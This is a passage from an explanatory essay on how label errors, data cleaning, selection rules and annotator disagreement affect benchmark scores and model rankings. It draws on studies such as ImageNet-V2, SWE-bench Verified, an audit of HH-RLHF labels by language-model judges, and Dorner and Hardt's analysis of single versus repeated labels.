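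Part of the difference may come from incorrect labels. The Wikipedia collection includes cases where one word replaced another with a different meaning, which could change the right answer to a question. Zhao and colleagues kept their program from altering numbers, accepting slightly less realistic noise so that the results would reflect typos and not changed quantities. Zhu and colleagues found that failures on school maths problems mostly involved numbers. If any typo turned one number into another, a model that correctly solved the altered problem would have been marked wrong because the published answer no longer applied.

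Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, had crowd workers write messy requests, then labelled the slots by hand to build a slot-filling test with natural noise. A model trained only on clean requests fell from an F1 of 95.8 to 64.3 on typos, 82.1 on speech-recognition errors and 82.2 on wordy requests. The fall on typos was much larger than the 5 to 9 points that Sengupta and colleagues' model lost on misspellings. The two studies used different data and models, so the noise is only one possible reason for the difference. However, most of the misspellings in Sengupta and colleagues' study fell outside the details that the model had to extract. Leaving those details intact makes the labels easy to preserve, but it may also make the test too easy.

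Liu and colleagues also tried to repair their model by training it on noise generated by simple rules. Training on random letter changes recovered 38% of the performance lost on typos but none of the performance lost on paraphrases. Such rules can imitate typos much better than they can imitate the ways people rephrase things. A developer who tests only with generated typos may therefore miss the failures that are hardest to fix.

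Simulated people raise a similar problem. Ray and colleagues used language models with synthetic voices as customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator's choices, such as when to share information and how to react to mistakes. Recordings of real callers would be better evidence, but someone would have to work out what each caller wanted before anyone could score the agent.

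### When future inputs will be cleaner than the archive

In the cases so far, the curated data has been cleaner than the data in use. Companies often face the opposite situation, because their only data is an old archive that is messier than their new inputs. Apostolova and Kreek (2018), in *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies*, asked whether a text classifier's scores on such an archive predict how well it will do on the documents it later receives.

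Kreek worked for an insurance company. The two researchers first listed the faults in real company records, with help from business experts. Exporting had cut some documents short, and others contained long passages of irrelevant text. Some labels depended on information that was not in the document. One report of a car accident could appear several times with conflicting labels, because each person involved had a separate medical billing code.

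Apostolova and Kreek then reproduced these faults in three fairly clean public datasets: about 19,000 forum messages, just over a million Yelp reviews, and about 115,000 documents from five easily distinguished sources. They set aside 30% of each dataset as a clean test set, to represent future inputs, and added increasing amounts of noise to the other 70%. At the 50% level, they cut half of the documents to half their length, put irrelevant text into half of them, and flipped half of the labels in half of the categories. They also duplicated some documents and gave the copies conflicting labels.

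They trained three common kinds of classifier on the noisy portion and scored each by cross-validation and on the clean test set. Cross-validation, the usual method when only an archive is available, repeatedly holds back a different part of the noisy data for scoring and trains on the rest. Accuracy was higher on the clean set in every case, by an average of 11% at the 25% noise level and 25% at the 50% level. At the lower level, the difference ranged from about 8% to 16% across datasets and classifiers. A company that relied on cross-validation would have underestimated its classifier's accuracy and might have abandoned a useful model.

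Apostolova and Kreek increased both kinds of noise together, so their experiment does not separate the effects. A rough calculation suggests that wrong labels alone could produce a difference of this size. At the 50% level, about a quarter of the labels are wrong even before counting the duplicates. A perfect classifier would then score about 75% on the noisy data and 100% on the clean data, which is a third higher. Shortened and padded documents are also harder to classify, but we can't tell how much they contributed.

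A test on archived inputs can also underestimate or overestimate a system's performance, depending on whether new inputs are cleaner or messier than the archived ones. If an insurer's archive consists of badly scanned letters and claims now arrive through a web form, its classifier will probably do better in use than on the archive. If the archive consists of typed forms and customers now send photographs of handwritten notes, it will probably do worse. The test inputs should resemble the ones the system will receive. The labels should be correct in both cases, because a customer who reports a burst pipe wants the claim to go to the team that handles water damage, even if clerks often sent such claims elsewhere.

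### When noisy training labels make the better score the worse guide

Archives usually supply training data as well as test data, and wrong labels in training can change how well a model performs on new inputs. Across many datasets, models that do better on ordinary data also tend to do better on shifted data, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, a developer can choose a robust model without any shifted data, by choosing the one with the best score on ordinary data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong training labels can reverse the pattern.

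Sanyal and colleagues first trained networks to classify handwritten digits as below five or not. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label in training and predicted it less well in the shifted test. They also corrupted some of the training labels, and trained each network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. When few labels were wrong, the networks that did better on ordinary digits also did better on shifted ones, but when many were wrong, those that did better on ordinary digits did worse on shifted ones. The shifted test contained no label noise, so the reversal came from a change in the models, not from scoring errors.

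The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, each kind of site was paired with a particular region of the world, so models could use the region as a shortcut. Sanyal and colleagues applied label noise with a probability of 50%, trained more than 400 models with different designs and settings, and tested them on images from a later period. Among models that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on ordinary images tended to have lower accuracy on the later ones, whereas the two accuracies rose together among models trained on correct labels.

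The reversal occurred only in models that fitted the wrong labels completely. Some models did not, because Sanyal and colleagues stopped training early, used smaller networks or penalised complicated solutions more heavily. In those models the two accuracies still rose together, though less closely than with correct labels. The reversal also depended on the shortcut. When the researchers kept the noisy labels but removed the link between region and site, the two accuracies were almost unrelated.

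No sensible rule can reproduce a random mistake, so to match a wrong label, a model has to memorise something accidental about the image, such as a patch of colour in one corner. These features do little harm while new images resemble the training images, but they can mislead the model once the images change.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose it gives weight to k irrelevant features, and a shift changes only those features. Then an item that it classified as "yes" before the shift gets the answer "no" afterwards with a probability of at least

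1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)²/(2σ²M²).

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of the irrelevant weights, γ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against them, σ is the spread of the shift in each feature, and C is the highest total that any item receives. The bound applies when C is less than kτγ, which means the average push is large enough to overturn the answer. If τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 1, the probability of a changed answer is at least 22% with 50 irrelevant features and at least 99% with 100.

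More training data does not always make a model more robust. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets with noisy labels improved accuracy on ordinary data but reduced it on shifted data. The classifier gave weight to more of the irrelevant features because it had more wrong labels to memorise.

These results may not carry over to real archives. Sanyal and colleagues added the wrong labels themselves, and their 50% rate for the satellite images is about five times the error rate that auditors estimated for QuickDraw's test set. They also built the shortcuts into the training data. The experiments show that the reversal can happen, but not how often it happens with the errors people make in ordinary labeling.

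Sometimes the models that do worst on shifted data really are the most accurate on ordinary data. Correcting the labels of an ordinary test set would not expose this problem. Adding messy or shifted inputs would expose it only if their labels were reliable enough to show which answers were wrong. A test set's inputs and labels therefore have to be assessed separately, and a set that nobody has cleaned may still have the wrong inputs, the wrong labels or both.

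## What cleaning removes, and who decides what is correct

Supporters of uncleaned data also claim that cleaning removes hard cases and so makes models look better than they are. Whether it does depends on why reviewers remove an item. The label may be wrong, as in the cookie problem, where the answer key gives 2 instead of 14. The question may be faulty, as in the problem about cow stalls, so that no answer is clearly right. Or the item may be hard or ambiguous, like a photograph of a tiger mostly hidden by grass, or the question of whether a burrito is a sandwich. These last items contain no mistakes, and removing them changes what the test measures.

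Suppose a test has 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, all correctly labelled. A cleaning team removes 160 of the hard ones because its annotators could not agree on their labels.

| | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the remaining 840 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Model B | 92% | 75% | 88.6% | 91.2% |

Both scores rise, although neither model has changed. If e is a model's accuracy on easy items, d its accuracy on hard items and h the share of items that are hard, then

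score = e − h(e − d).

Lowering h raises the score of every model that does worse on hard items, and the models with the largest difference between e and d gain the most. Here that is model A, the less robust of the two, which moves from second place to first.

Removing wrongly labelled items usually raises scores because models stop losing points for right answers. Removing hard items also raises scores, so a rise after cleaning doesn't show whether the test has become fairer or merely easier. Often it becomes both, because annotators mislabel hard items more often than easy ones, and deleting the mislabelled items therefore removes many hard ones. Correcting the labels instead keeps those items in the test.

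### How selection changes difficulty

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much selection matters in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, for which they built ImageNet-V2, the replica of ImageNet's test set. They collected new photographs from the image site Flickr and asked crowd workers to pick, from 48 candidates at a time, the ones that showed a given class. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The researchers then drew three test sets of 10,000 photographs each from the same pool, using a different rule for each set, and removed the wrongly labelled images they noticed.

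| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed the average score by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the least and most accurate convolutional networks the researchers tested, excluding AlexNet, a model from 2012, and others of similar accuracy. Some of the 14 points may come from label errors that the researchers missed, since workers are less likely to pick a mislabelled photograph. The result still supports the claim that strict agreement rules make a test easier.

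The top row of the table is the set now known as ImageNet-V2. Its selection frequencies matched those of the original images, yet accuracy fell by almost 12 points. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the fall to chance variation in the workers' votes.

About ten workers judged each photograph. If 60% of all workers would pick a photograph, it has a 12% chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten. The Flickr pool contained many mediocre photographs, so some of those with eight votes had got them by chance. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a similar vote years before, and fewer of them were mediocre. So when the researchers matched a new photograph with an old one that also had eight votes, the new one was likely to be less clear.

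Engstrom and colleagues describe the effect with a simplified model. The true selection frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. Those in ImageNet follow a beta distribution with parameters α + 1 and β. If n workers judge each photograph, a share

n/(n + α + β)

of the replica has the same distribution as ImageNet, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, ten workers leave 29% of the replica looking like the pool, and 40 workers leave 9%.

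To measure the real effect, 40 new workers judged each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replica, so the two sets had not matched after all. Accounting for the new votes reduced the estimated average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining chance variation reduced it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the votes reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

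The last figure depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Engstrom and colleagues did not model differences between workers, some of whom pick more images than others regardless of what they are shown, and they suspect that modelling these differences would explain more of the fall. They paid and screened their workers differently from Recht and colleagues but found the same bias in the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five votes per photograph instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

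Most of what looked like a failure to cope with new photographs came from a small, unintended difference in how strictly two teams had filtered them. The models do perform worse on less clear photographs, but the size of the drop depends on how many of them a test contains. A company would need to know how many its own users send, and it couldn't estimate that from the raw pool. Many of the images Flickr returned had little or nothing to do with the search term, so an unfiltered test set would mostly have added wrong labels.

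### Impossible tasks and realistic ones

Removing items doubled one model's score on SWE-bench, which tests coding agents on repairing real software. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one, users had reported that a program accepted a setting and then ignored it. To pass the automated check, an agent had to make the program give a warning in the exact words that the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

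OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for checks that might reject a valid solution. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and it acknowledges that such a strict rule also removes sound ones. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for the new test, SWE-bench Verified. The best result for its GPT-4o model with openly available agent software rose from 16% to 33.2%.

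Easier tasks explain some of this rise. The developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with 9% of the tasks in the new test. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of these long tasks, that change alone would have raised its score only from 16% to about 19%. A shift towards the very shortest tasks could have added more, so OpenAI also compared tasks with similar time estimates. Scores rose within these groups as well, most clearly in the two with the shortest tasks, as we would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks of every length. The comparison is not conclusive, because two tasks that take an engineer equally long may not be equally hard for a model.

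The scores also show that some of the discarded tasks were solvable. If the 1,699 tasks were typical of the full test, GPT-4o must have solved roughly 8% of the ones OpenAI discarded.

OpenAI's rule removed both vague tasks and tasks with overly strict checks. Kim and colleagues found that real requests are often vague too. A test without vague tasks is therefore a worse guide to how the agent would do with real developers, though it is fairer to the agent. Overly strict checks are less realistic, since few users would reject a working repair over the wording of a warning they never asked for.

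### Images that never get a score

Selection can also happen before anyone assigns a label. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a deep-learning system to detect diabetic eye disease. Staff had taken some of the photographs in poor light. The system required images of a certain quality, which the clinics could not always produce with their limited resources.

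An earlier evaluation could not have revealed this problem, because all its images were gradable. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The labels themselves were about as trustworthy as such labels can be, because a panel of international retinal specialists settled the correct grades.

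Suppose a system correctly grades 95% of gradable images and rejects 10% of all images clinics take. It scores 95% in an evaluation like this one, but only 85.5% of patients get a correct grade from their first photograph. Rejecting a blurred image may well be the safest response, but the patient still needs another photograph or a visit to a specialist, and a clinic would want to know how often that will happen.

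Even after careful review, experts can't assign a disease grade to an image that shows too little of the eye. But the image can stay in the test if the correct response is to retake the photograph or refer the patient. It is then a hard input with a clear label, and the test can count both the usable images that the system rejects and the unusable images that it grades.

### Wrong labels that every model matches

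To save time, reviewers often inspect only the items that a model got wrong. Vendrow and colleagues did this, as did the reviewers in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, who re-examined 138 tasks that the o3 model kept failing.

Such a review misses wrong labels that every model matches, so it can make a score less accurate. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 of them mislabelled, and a model answers 900 correctly. On 20 of the mislabelled items the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, and on the other 30 it is right. Reviewers check every item on which the model and the key differ, and they make no mistakes.

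| Model's answer | Label | Items | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 870 | Correct | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Mistake | Correct |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 20 | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | 80 | Mistake | Mistake |
| **Score** | | 1,000 | 89% | 92% |

The model's true accuracy is 90%. Before the review, the answer key marked 30 of its correct answers wrong and 20 of its incorrect answers right, so its score was one percentage point too low. The reviewers fixed the 30 errors but never saw the other 20 items, so the score is now two percentage points too high. When reviewers check only the items that one model missed, corrections to the key can only raise that model's score.

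Using several models helps, because a wrong label is then missed only if all of them repeat it. However, models often make the same mistakes, as EVA-02 and GPT-4o did on ImageNet. If EVA-02 repeated 61% of the wrong labels and GPT-4o independently repeated 38%, a review based on the two would miss about 23% of those labels. It would miss more if both models tend to make mistakes on the same photographs. Confident learning has a similar weakness, since it misses a wrong label when its classifier gives that label a high probability. Coding tests have a similar problem when an automated check accepts a faulty repair.

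Reviewers can estimate how many wrong labels they have missed by also checking a random sample of the items where the models agree with the key. In the example, 20 of those 890 items have wrong labels, or about one in 45.

Models can also limit the answers that reviewers consider. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had reviewers reclassify 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Choosing among 1,000 classes is impractical, so the researchers offered a short list for each photograph, drawn from the existing label and the top five guesses of ten models. If the right class was not on the list, reviewers could not choose it.

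### Who decides that a label is wrong

Tsipras and colleagues found that whether people accept a label depends partly on the question they are asked, which complicates the assumption in these examples that a careful reviewer can recognise a wrong label. ImageNet's builders had shown workers one class at a time and asked which photographs contained it. When the researchers asked the same question about other classes, workers accepted another label at least as often as the published one for nearly 40% of the photographs. Some of these photographs showed several objects. In others, workers accepted several names for a single object because they did not know that ImageNet treated them as separate classes. Workers accepted far fewer labels when asked to choose among the possible ones.

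Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2022), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, ask "who gets to decide that some annotation is incorrect?" They studied entity linking, in which a model finds names in a text and connects each one to the right Wikipedia page. Crowd workers checked links in eight datasets. Some links came from the published answer key and others from two models, and the workers could approve, change or delete each one. The workers approved the models' links about as often as the key's, and in many cases more often.

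This shows that a model's answer can differ from the key and still satisfy a person who examines it. It does not prove that the models were more accurate than the key, because approving a plausible link is easier than finding the best one, and only one worker checked each document for each source.

AI systems now do some of this judging. HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two replies by an AI assistant. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited its 8,552 test pairs in July 2026. The paper measured how a language model's confidence in each human choice changed when the model was first shown similar pairs with their labels, and flagged the 450 pairs with the most unusual changes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that most undermined its label, and judged whether either label was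 wrong.

Gemini found 191 wrong labels. In one conversation, a user who had been drinking asked whether it was safe to drive. The reply labelled as better by humans suggested that the user try driving first to find out. The other reply advised against driving drunk and offered to call a car.

Few people would defend that label, but many of the others were less clearly wrong. Song and colleagues gave the same pairs to two more judges, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three judges rejected the label in 118 cases, and all three did in 38. Gemini had accepted about 20 of those 118 labels, so another judge agreed with only about half of its 191 rejections.

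Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to strictness. Gemini reported an error in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also often disagreed about which labels were wrong. If they had differed only in strictness, Gemini and Llama would have agreed on almost 97% of the comparisons, but each pair of judges agreed on between 60% and 68%. Judges who reported errors at the same rates but chose the cases at random would have agreed on 53% to 57%.

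The audit found errors in 0.4%, 1.4% or 2.2% of the test set, depending on how many judges had to agree. The judges examined only a small part of the data, so none of these figures is the label error rate. For comparison, Gemini also examined randomly chosen pairs and rejected the labels on 18.4% of them. At that rate, it would reject nearly 1,600 labels across the whole test set.

No person rechecked the labels, so we can't tell how many of those rejections would be right. Three other language models disagreed with the human choice in 87% to 95% of the 38 unanimous cases, compared with about 37% of all test pairs. Those 38 are therefore the strongest candidates for correction, though Song and colleagues note that language models may share the same preferences. Before calling the revised labels gold, a team would have to say who judged them, what rule the judges used, and how many judges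 had to agree.

### Disagreement that is not error

Some items have no single right answer. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement among annotators often provides information about the item and should not be treated as noise. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" to distinguish such disagreement from error.

Some datasets therefore keep all the votes. ChaosNLI has 100 votes for each of several thousand textual-inference items. CIFAR-10H has about 51 for each of 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a popular test of image classifiers. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that on average 95.4% of the votes for a CIFAR-10H photograph agree with the majority. Some photographs are much less clear. Among those that CIFAR-10 labels as cats, the share of people who saw a cat ranges from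 100% down to 4%. In another of the paper's datasets, of pig pictures in four classes, average agreement is only 65.3%.

The choice between using the majority vote and using all the votes can reverse the verdict on a model. The tweet "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" split Leonardelli and colleagues' five annotators three to two. Suppose 100 people vote on it, and 60 call it offensive while 40 do not. Under majority scoring, the label is "offensive" and the 40 other votes disappear. Scoring against the full distribution compares the model's probabilities with the votes. Schmarje and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this, which is zero when the two match exactly. If the model gives "offensive" a probability of p, its divergence from the votes is

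0.6 ln(0.6/p) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − p)).

| Model | Probability of "offensive" | Majority scoring | Divergence from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | Right | 0.56 |
| Y | 60% | Right | 0 |
| Z | 45% | Wrong | 0.05 |

Majority scoring rates X and Y as equally good and marks Z wrong. Measured against the full distribution, Z is nearly as good as Y, and X is by far the worst because it gives almost all its probability to one answer when people disagree.

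One reply is that a test needs a defined right answer. A moderation system has to leave the tweet up or take it down, however the votes split. A vote distribution also describes only the people who happened to vote. It includes their careless mistakes, and a model that predicts those mistakes gets a better score. If the platform has a rule that permits obvious metaphors, the tweet is acceptable and the 60 people who called it offensive misapplied the rule.

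This reply is convincing where such a rule exists, or where later events settle the matter, as when a biopsy shows whether a tumour was malignant. Even a very divisive item then has a correct label and belongs in the test. Without a rule or an outcome, the majority label records only which side had more votes, and a small panel's majority can differ from the population's. If 60% of a large population would call the tweet offensive, a panel of five random members has a 32% chance of reaching the opposite verdict.

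Ambiguity can therefore produce a false robustness gap. A model that always gives the answer most people would choose scores 100% on tidy items that everyone reads the same way. On messy items that split people 60 to 40, it scores about 68% if the labels are majority votes from panels of five, because about 32% of those panels choose the less popular answer. The 32-point gap comes entirely from treating narrow votes as correct, since the model gives the most popular answer on both sets.

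## Why noisy labels may still rank models correctly

Wrong labels can distort every model's score and still leave the models in the right order, which is often all anyone needs. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. The best support for the idea that comparisons stay correct despite wrong labels is Dorner and Hardt's proof that, with a fixed number of labels, one noisy label per item is usually the best way to find the better of two classifiers.

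A wrong label affects a comparison only where the two models give different answers. If both answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, both gain a point or both miss one, whatever the key has. If they differ, exactly one of them matches the key. Suppose that only the better model is right on a share b of the items, and only the worse model on a share w. The better model's true margin, ε, is b − w. If the labels on these items are right with probability q, the better model alone scores a point on a share qb + (1 − q)w of the items, and the worse model alone on (1 − q)b + qw. Subtracting gives

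expected measured margin = (2q − 1)(b − w) = (2q − 1)ε,

which is positive whenever q is above one half. On average, then, the better model stays ahead. In any one test, though, the luck of which items were chosen and which labels came out wrong can still put the worse model first, and a smaller margin makes that more likely. More accurate labels reduce the risk, and so do more items.

### One label or three

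Suppose a team can afford 1,500 labels from annotators who are right 80% of the time. It can label 1,500 items once each, or 500 items three times each and take the majority label. It wants to compare two models with true accuracies of 85% and 80%, whose errors are independent of each other and of the label errors.

| | 1,500 items, one label each | 500 items, three votes each |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 80% | 89.6% |
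| Expected measured margin | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Probability that the better model scores higher | about 98% | about 95% |

Voting raises 2q − 1 from 0.6 to 0.792, so the expected margin grows by a factor of 1.32. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so tripling the items reduces it by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The extra items therefore help more than the extra votes, and they would even if three votes made every label correct, because the margin would then grow only by a factor of 1.67.

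The result does not depend on choosing 80%. With three votes, the margin grows by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1.5. With five votes, it grows by a factor of 1.47 when q = 0.8, well short of √5 (about 2.24). Dorner and Hardt prove that the gain from m votes is always smaller than √m.

### From a rough comparison to a proof

That inequality is enough to compare the guarantees that the two designs get from Hoeffding's inequality, which sets an upper limit on the probability that an average falls far from its expected value. But the limit may exceed the true probability by more for one design than for the other, so the design with the weaker guarantee could still be better. Dorner and Hardt therefore used Cramér's theorem, which describes exactly how fast the probability of a rare outcome falls as a sample grows.

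Give each item +1 if only the better model matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if they agree. Call the probabilities of these results x, y and z. The test fails to identify the better model if the total is zero or less. For a large number of items, n, the probability of failure shrinks roughly in proportion to rⁿ, where

r = 2√(xy) + z.

If x and y are equal, r is 1 and a larger test doesn't help. The further apart they are, the smaller r becomes. For the two models above, single labels give x = 0.16, y = 0.13 and r = 0.9984. Labeling three items once each multiplies the failure probability by r³, or 0.9953. Using three votes on one item instead gives r = 0.9973, which reduces the failure probability less. The difference is tiny for three labels, but it compounds over the whole budget.

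The proof has to cover every value of q. At q = 0.5 the labels are coin flips, so neither design provides any information. Dorner and Hardt show that the advantage of single labels in the rate of shrinkage grows steadily as q rises from 0.5 to 1, where every label is already right and the extra votes add nothing. They then extend the argument to models that tend to fail on the same items, and to labels that are more accurate on some items than others.

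The theorem covers only sufficiently large budgets. Dorner and Hardt checked smaller ones by computer, using almost five billion combinations of accuracies and test sizes up to 1,001 items. Under their assumptions, repeated votes never did better, apart from differences of about one in a trillion, which they attribute to rounding. They conjecture that the result holds for budgets of every size.

The same mathematics shows how many models a test can compare. Suppose the best model is 85% accurate, its rivals are 75% accurate, and 75% of individual labels are right. With 1,500 items labelled once each, Dorner and Hardt can guarantee with 95% probability that the best of more than 17 models comes first. Applying their formula to 500 items with three votes each gives the same guarantee for only about three models.

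### What the theorem requires

Annotators have to be right more often than wrong on every item. Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one most of the annotator pool would give, so the majority is right by definition. In practice, the majority can be wrong. In one set of tweets that Chong and colleagues studied, it disagreed with experts on about a fifth of the words. Single labels from such a crowd would identify the model that better predicts the crowd's answers, which may not be the model the experts would choose.

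Voting usually helps less when some items are harder than others. If annotators are always right on half the items and right 60% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy is 80%, but three votes raise it only to 82.4%. If they were right 80% of the time on every item, three votes would raise it to 89.6%. Dorner and Hardt have to exclude the case where voting fails mainly on items that only the worse model gets right. The worse model loses points when those labels stay wrong, so repeated votes could favour the better model more than single labels would.

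Labelling more items once each also makes sense only if new items are cheap, as tweets are but scans of a rare tumour are not. At q = 0.8, by a rough calculation, three votes per item become the better choice once obtaining an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label.

The theorem applies only to questions with two possible answers. With more classes, two models can disagree and both be wrong. If label errors are uniform, the better model is still expected to score higher as long as the right label is more common than any single wrong one. But nobody has proved that one label per item is still the best use of the budget. Dorner and Hardt suspect that with many classes, taking the most common of several votes could sometimes be competitive.

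Finally, the aim must be to rank models. The two models in the example have accuracies of 85% and 80%, but with single labels they would score about 71% and 68%. Those scores would badly mislead a company deciding whether either model was good enough to release.

### How a worse model can win

None of this helps if the label errors favour the worse model. Let q_b be the label accuracy on items that only the better model gets right, and q_w the label accuracy on items that only the worse model gets right. The expected measured margin is then

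(2q_b − 1)b − (2q_w − 1)w.

Dorner and Hardt assume that q_b is at least as large as q_w. They have good reason to expect this in ordinary cases, because the items the better model fails are probably hard, and annotators are likely to make mistakes on them too. For example, if the better model fails only on the hardest tenth of items and the worse model guesses, every item that only the worse model gets right is in that tenth.

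The assumption can still fail. Suppose only the better model is right on 6% of the items and only the worse model is right on another 4%, for a true margin of two points. If the labels are 75% accurate on the first group and 95% accurate on the second, the expected measured margin is 0.5 × 6 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6 points, so the worse model appears to be ahead.

Adding more items now makes the wrong result more likely. With 1,000 singly labelled items, the worse model scores higher about 71% of the time, and with 10,000, about 97%. Collecting several votes per item would help if the annotators' mistakes are independent. The expected margin becomes +0.2 points with three votes per item and +0.8 with five. But if every annotator makes the same mistakes on the same items, more votes will not change the result.

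This can happen when the worse model has learned to repeat the label errors. Dorner and Hardt give the example of a model trained on part of the test set. A model can also learn annotators' habits from training data labelled in the same way as the test set, as EVA-02 did with ImageNet. Relabelling has reversed the order of models on some real test sets. Single labels can still be the better choice when q_w is above q_b. In about two thirds of such cases that Dorner and Hardt computed, one label per item gave the better model a higher chance of winning than repeated votes did.

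### Repeated votes and expert corrections

The theorem is about independent votes from the same pool of annotators, spread evenly over the items. But people who clean a test set usually have more careful reviewers check only the labels software has flagged.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no items, 5% of them with wrong labels, and software flags 1,000 items, including all 500 that are wrong. Half of the flagged labels would then be wrong, which is about the share Northcutt and colleagues found. If the label errors are independent of the models' errors, correcting them all increases the expected margin between two models by 11%. Adding data instead would take about 2,350 new items, with one label each, to make the models equally easy to tell apart. Having one expert check each flagged item is therefore worthwhile if a check costs less than about 2.3 ordinary labels. Sending each flagged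 item to five crowd workers would take 5,000 labels, more than twice the cost of the new items.

This calculation overstates how well the software works, because in practice the software misses some errors. It also leaves out experts' ability to correct mistakes that most annotators share, which is the strongest reason to use experts. In the example where the worse model appears to win, expert labels would restore the better model's full two-point lead.

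Another way to save labels is to collect two per item and ask for a third only when they disagree. Dorner and Hardt note that this could make repeated labelling more competitive. At q = 0.8, this method needs an average of 2.32 labels per item and gives the same accuracy as three votes. Single labels still do better by the rough test used above, because the margin grows by a factor of only 1.32, which is less than √2.32 ≈ 1.52.

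Dorner and Hardt do recommend collecting several labels for a small pilot sample, because disagreements can reveal unclear instructions or items that need annotators with special knowledge. Once the designers fix those problems, the remaining errors are more likely to be random. The advice does not apply directly to training data. According to *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025), training on all the raw labels seems to use data more efficiently when a model can represent all the uncertainty in them, while cleaned labels seem safer when it can't.

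### The same order on a much noisier dataset

The theorem covers two classes and idealised annotators. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested the broader claim in *ImageNot*, using 1,000 classes and no human labels. They started from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.8 billion captioned web images, and chose 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes, such as "cleats" and "batter". For each noun, they used a language model to find the 1,000 images whose captions best matched its dictionary definition. Nobody checked whether the images matched their captions.

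Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known image classifier designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), trained each from scratch on ImageNot, and tested it on other ImageNot images. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. The relative improvements also matched, with the best design about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on each.

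The researchers knew which order to expect, so they could have kept tuning a disappointing model until it reached its usual place. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget. They also compared average accuracy over 17 versions of the test images, most altered by blurring, cropping and similar changes. On this measure, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2, the usual leader, on both datasets. The noisy dataset thus reproduced a difference in robustness that the ordinary ranking did not show. In an earlier version of the study, with six designs, the order varied more from one alteration to another on ImageNot than on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt suspected that limited tuning was the cause.

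Recht and colleagues found that leading models ranked in almost the same order on replicas of ImageNet as on the original. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the order also stays largely the same when researchers change the scoring rule, for example by accepting any of several plausible labels for an image. The scoring rule has more effect on the size of the differences between models.

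ImageNot is still weak evidence about how to rank models with similar accuracy. The nine designs are very unlikely to have kept the same order by coincidence, but they span a decade of progress and a wide range of accuracy. A dataset that can separate AlexNet from EfficientNet may not be able to separate two models released in the same month. When Salaudeen and Hardt retrained the designs several times on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, the results of most of the best ones overlapped. They also cite work by Kornblith and colleagues in which rankings did not fully carry over to some smaller and older image collections.

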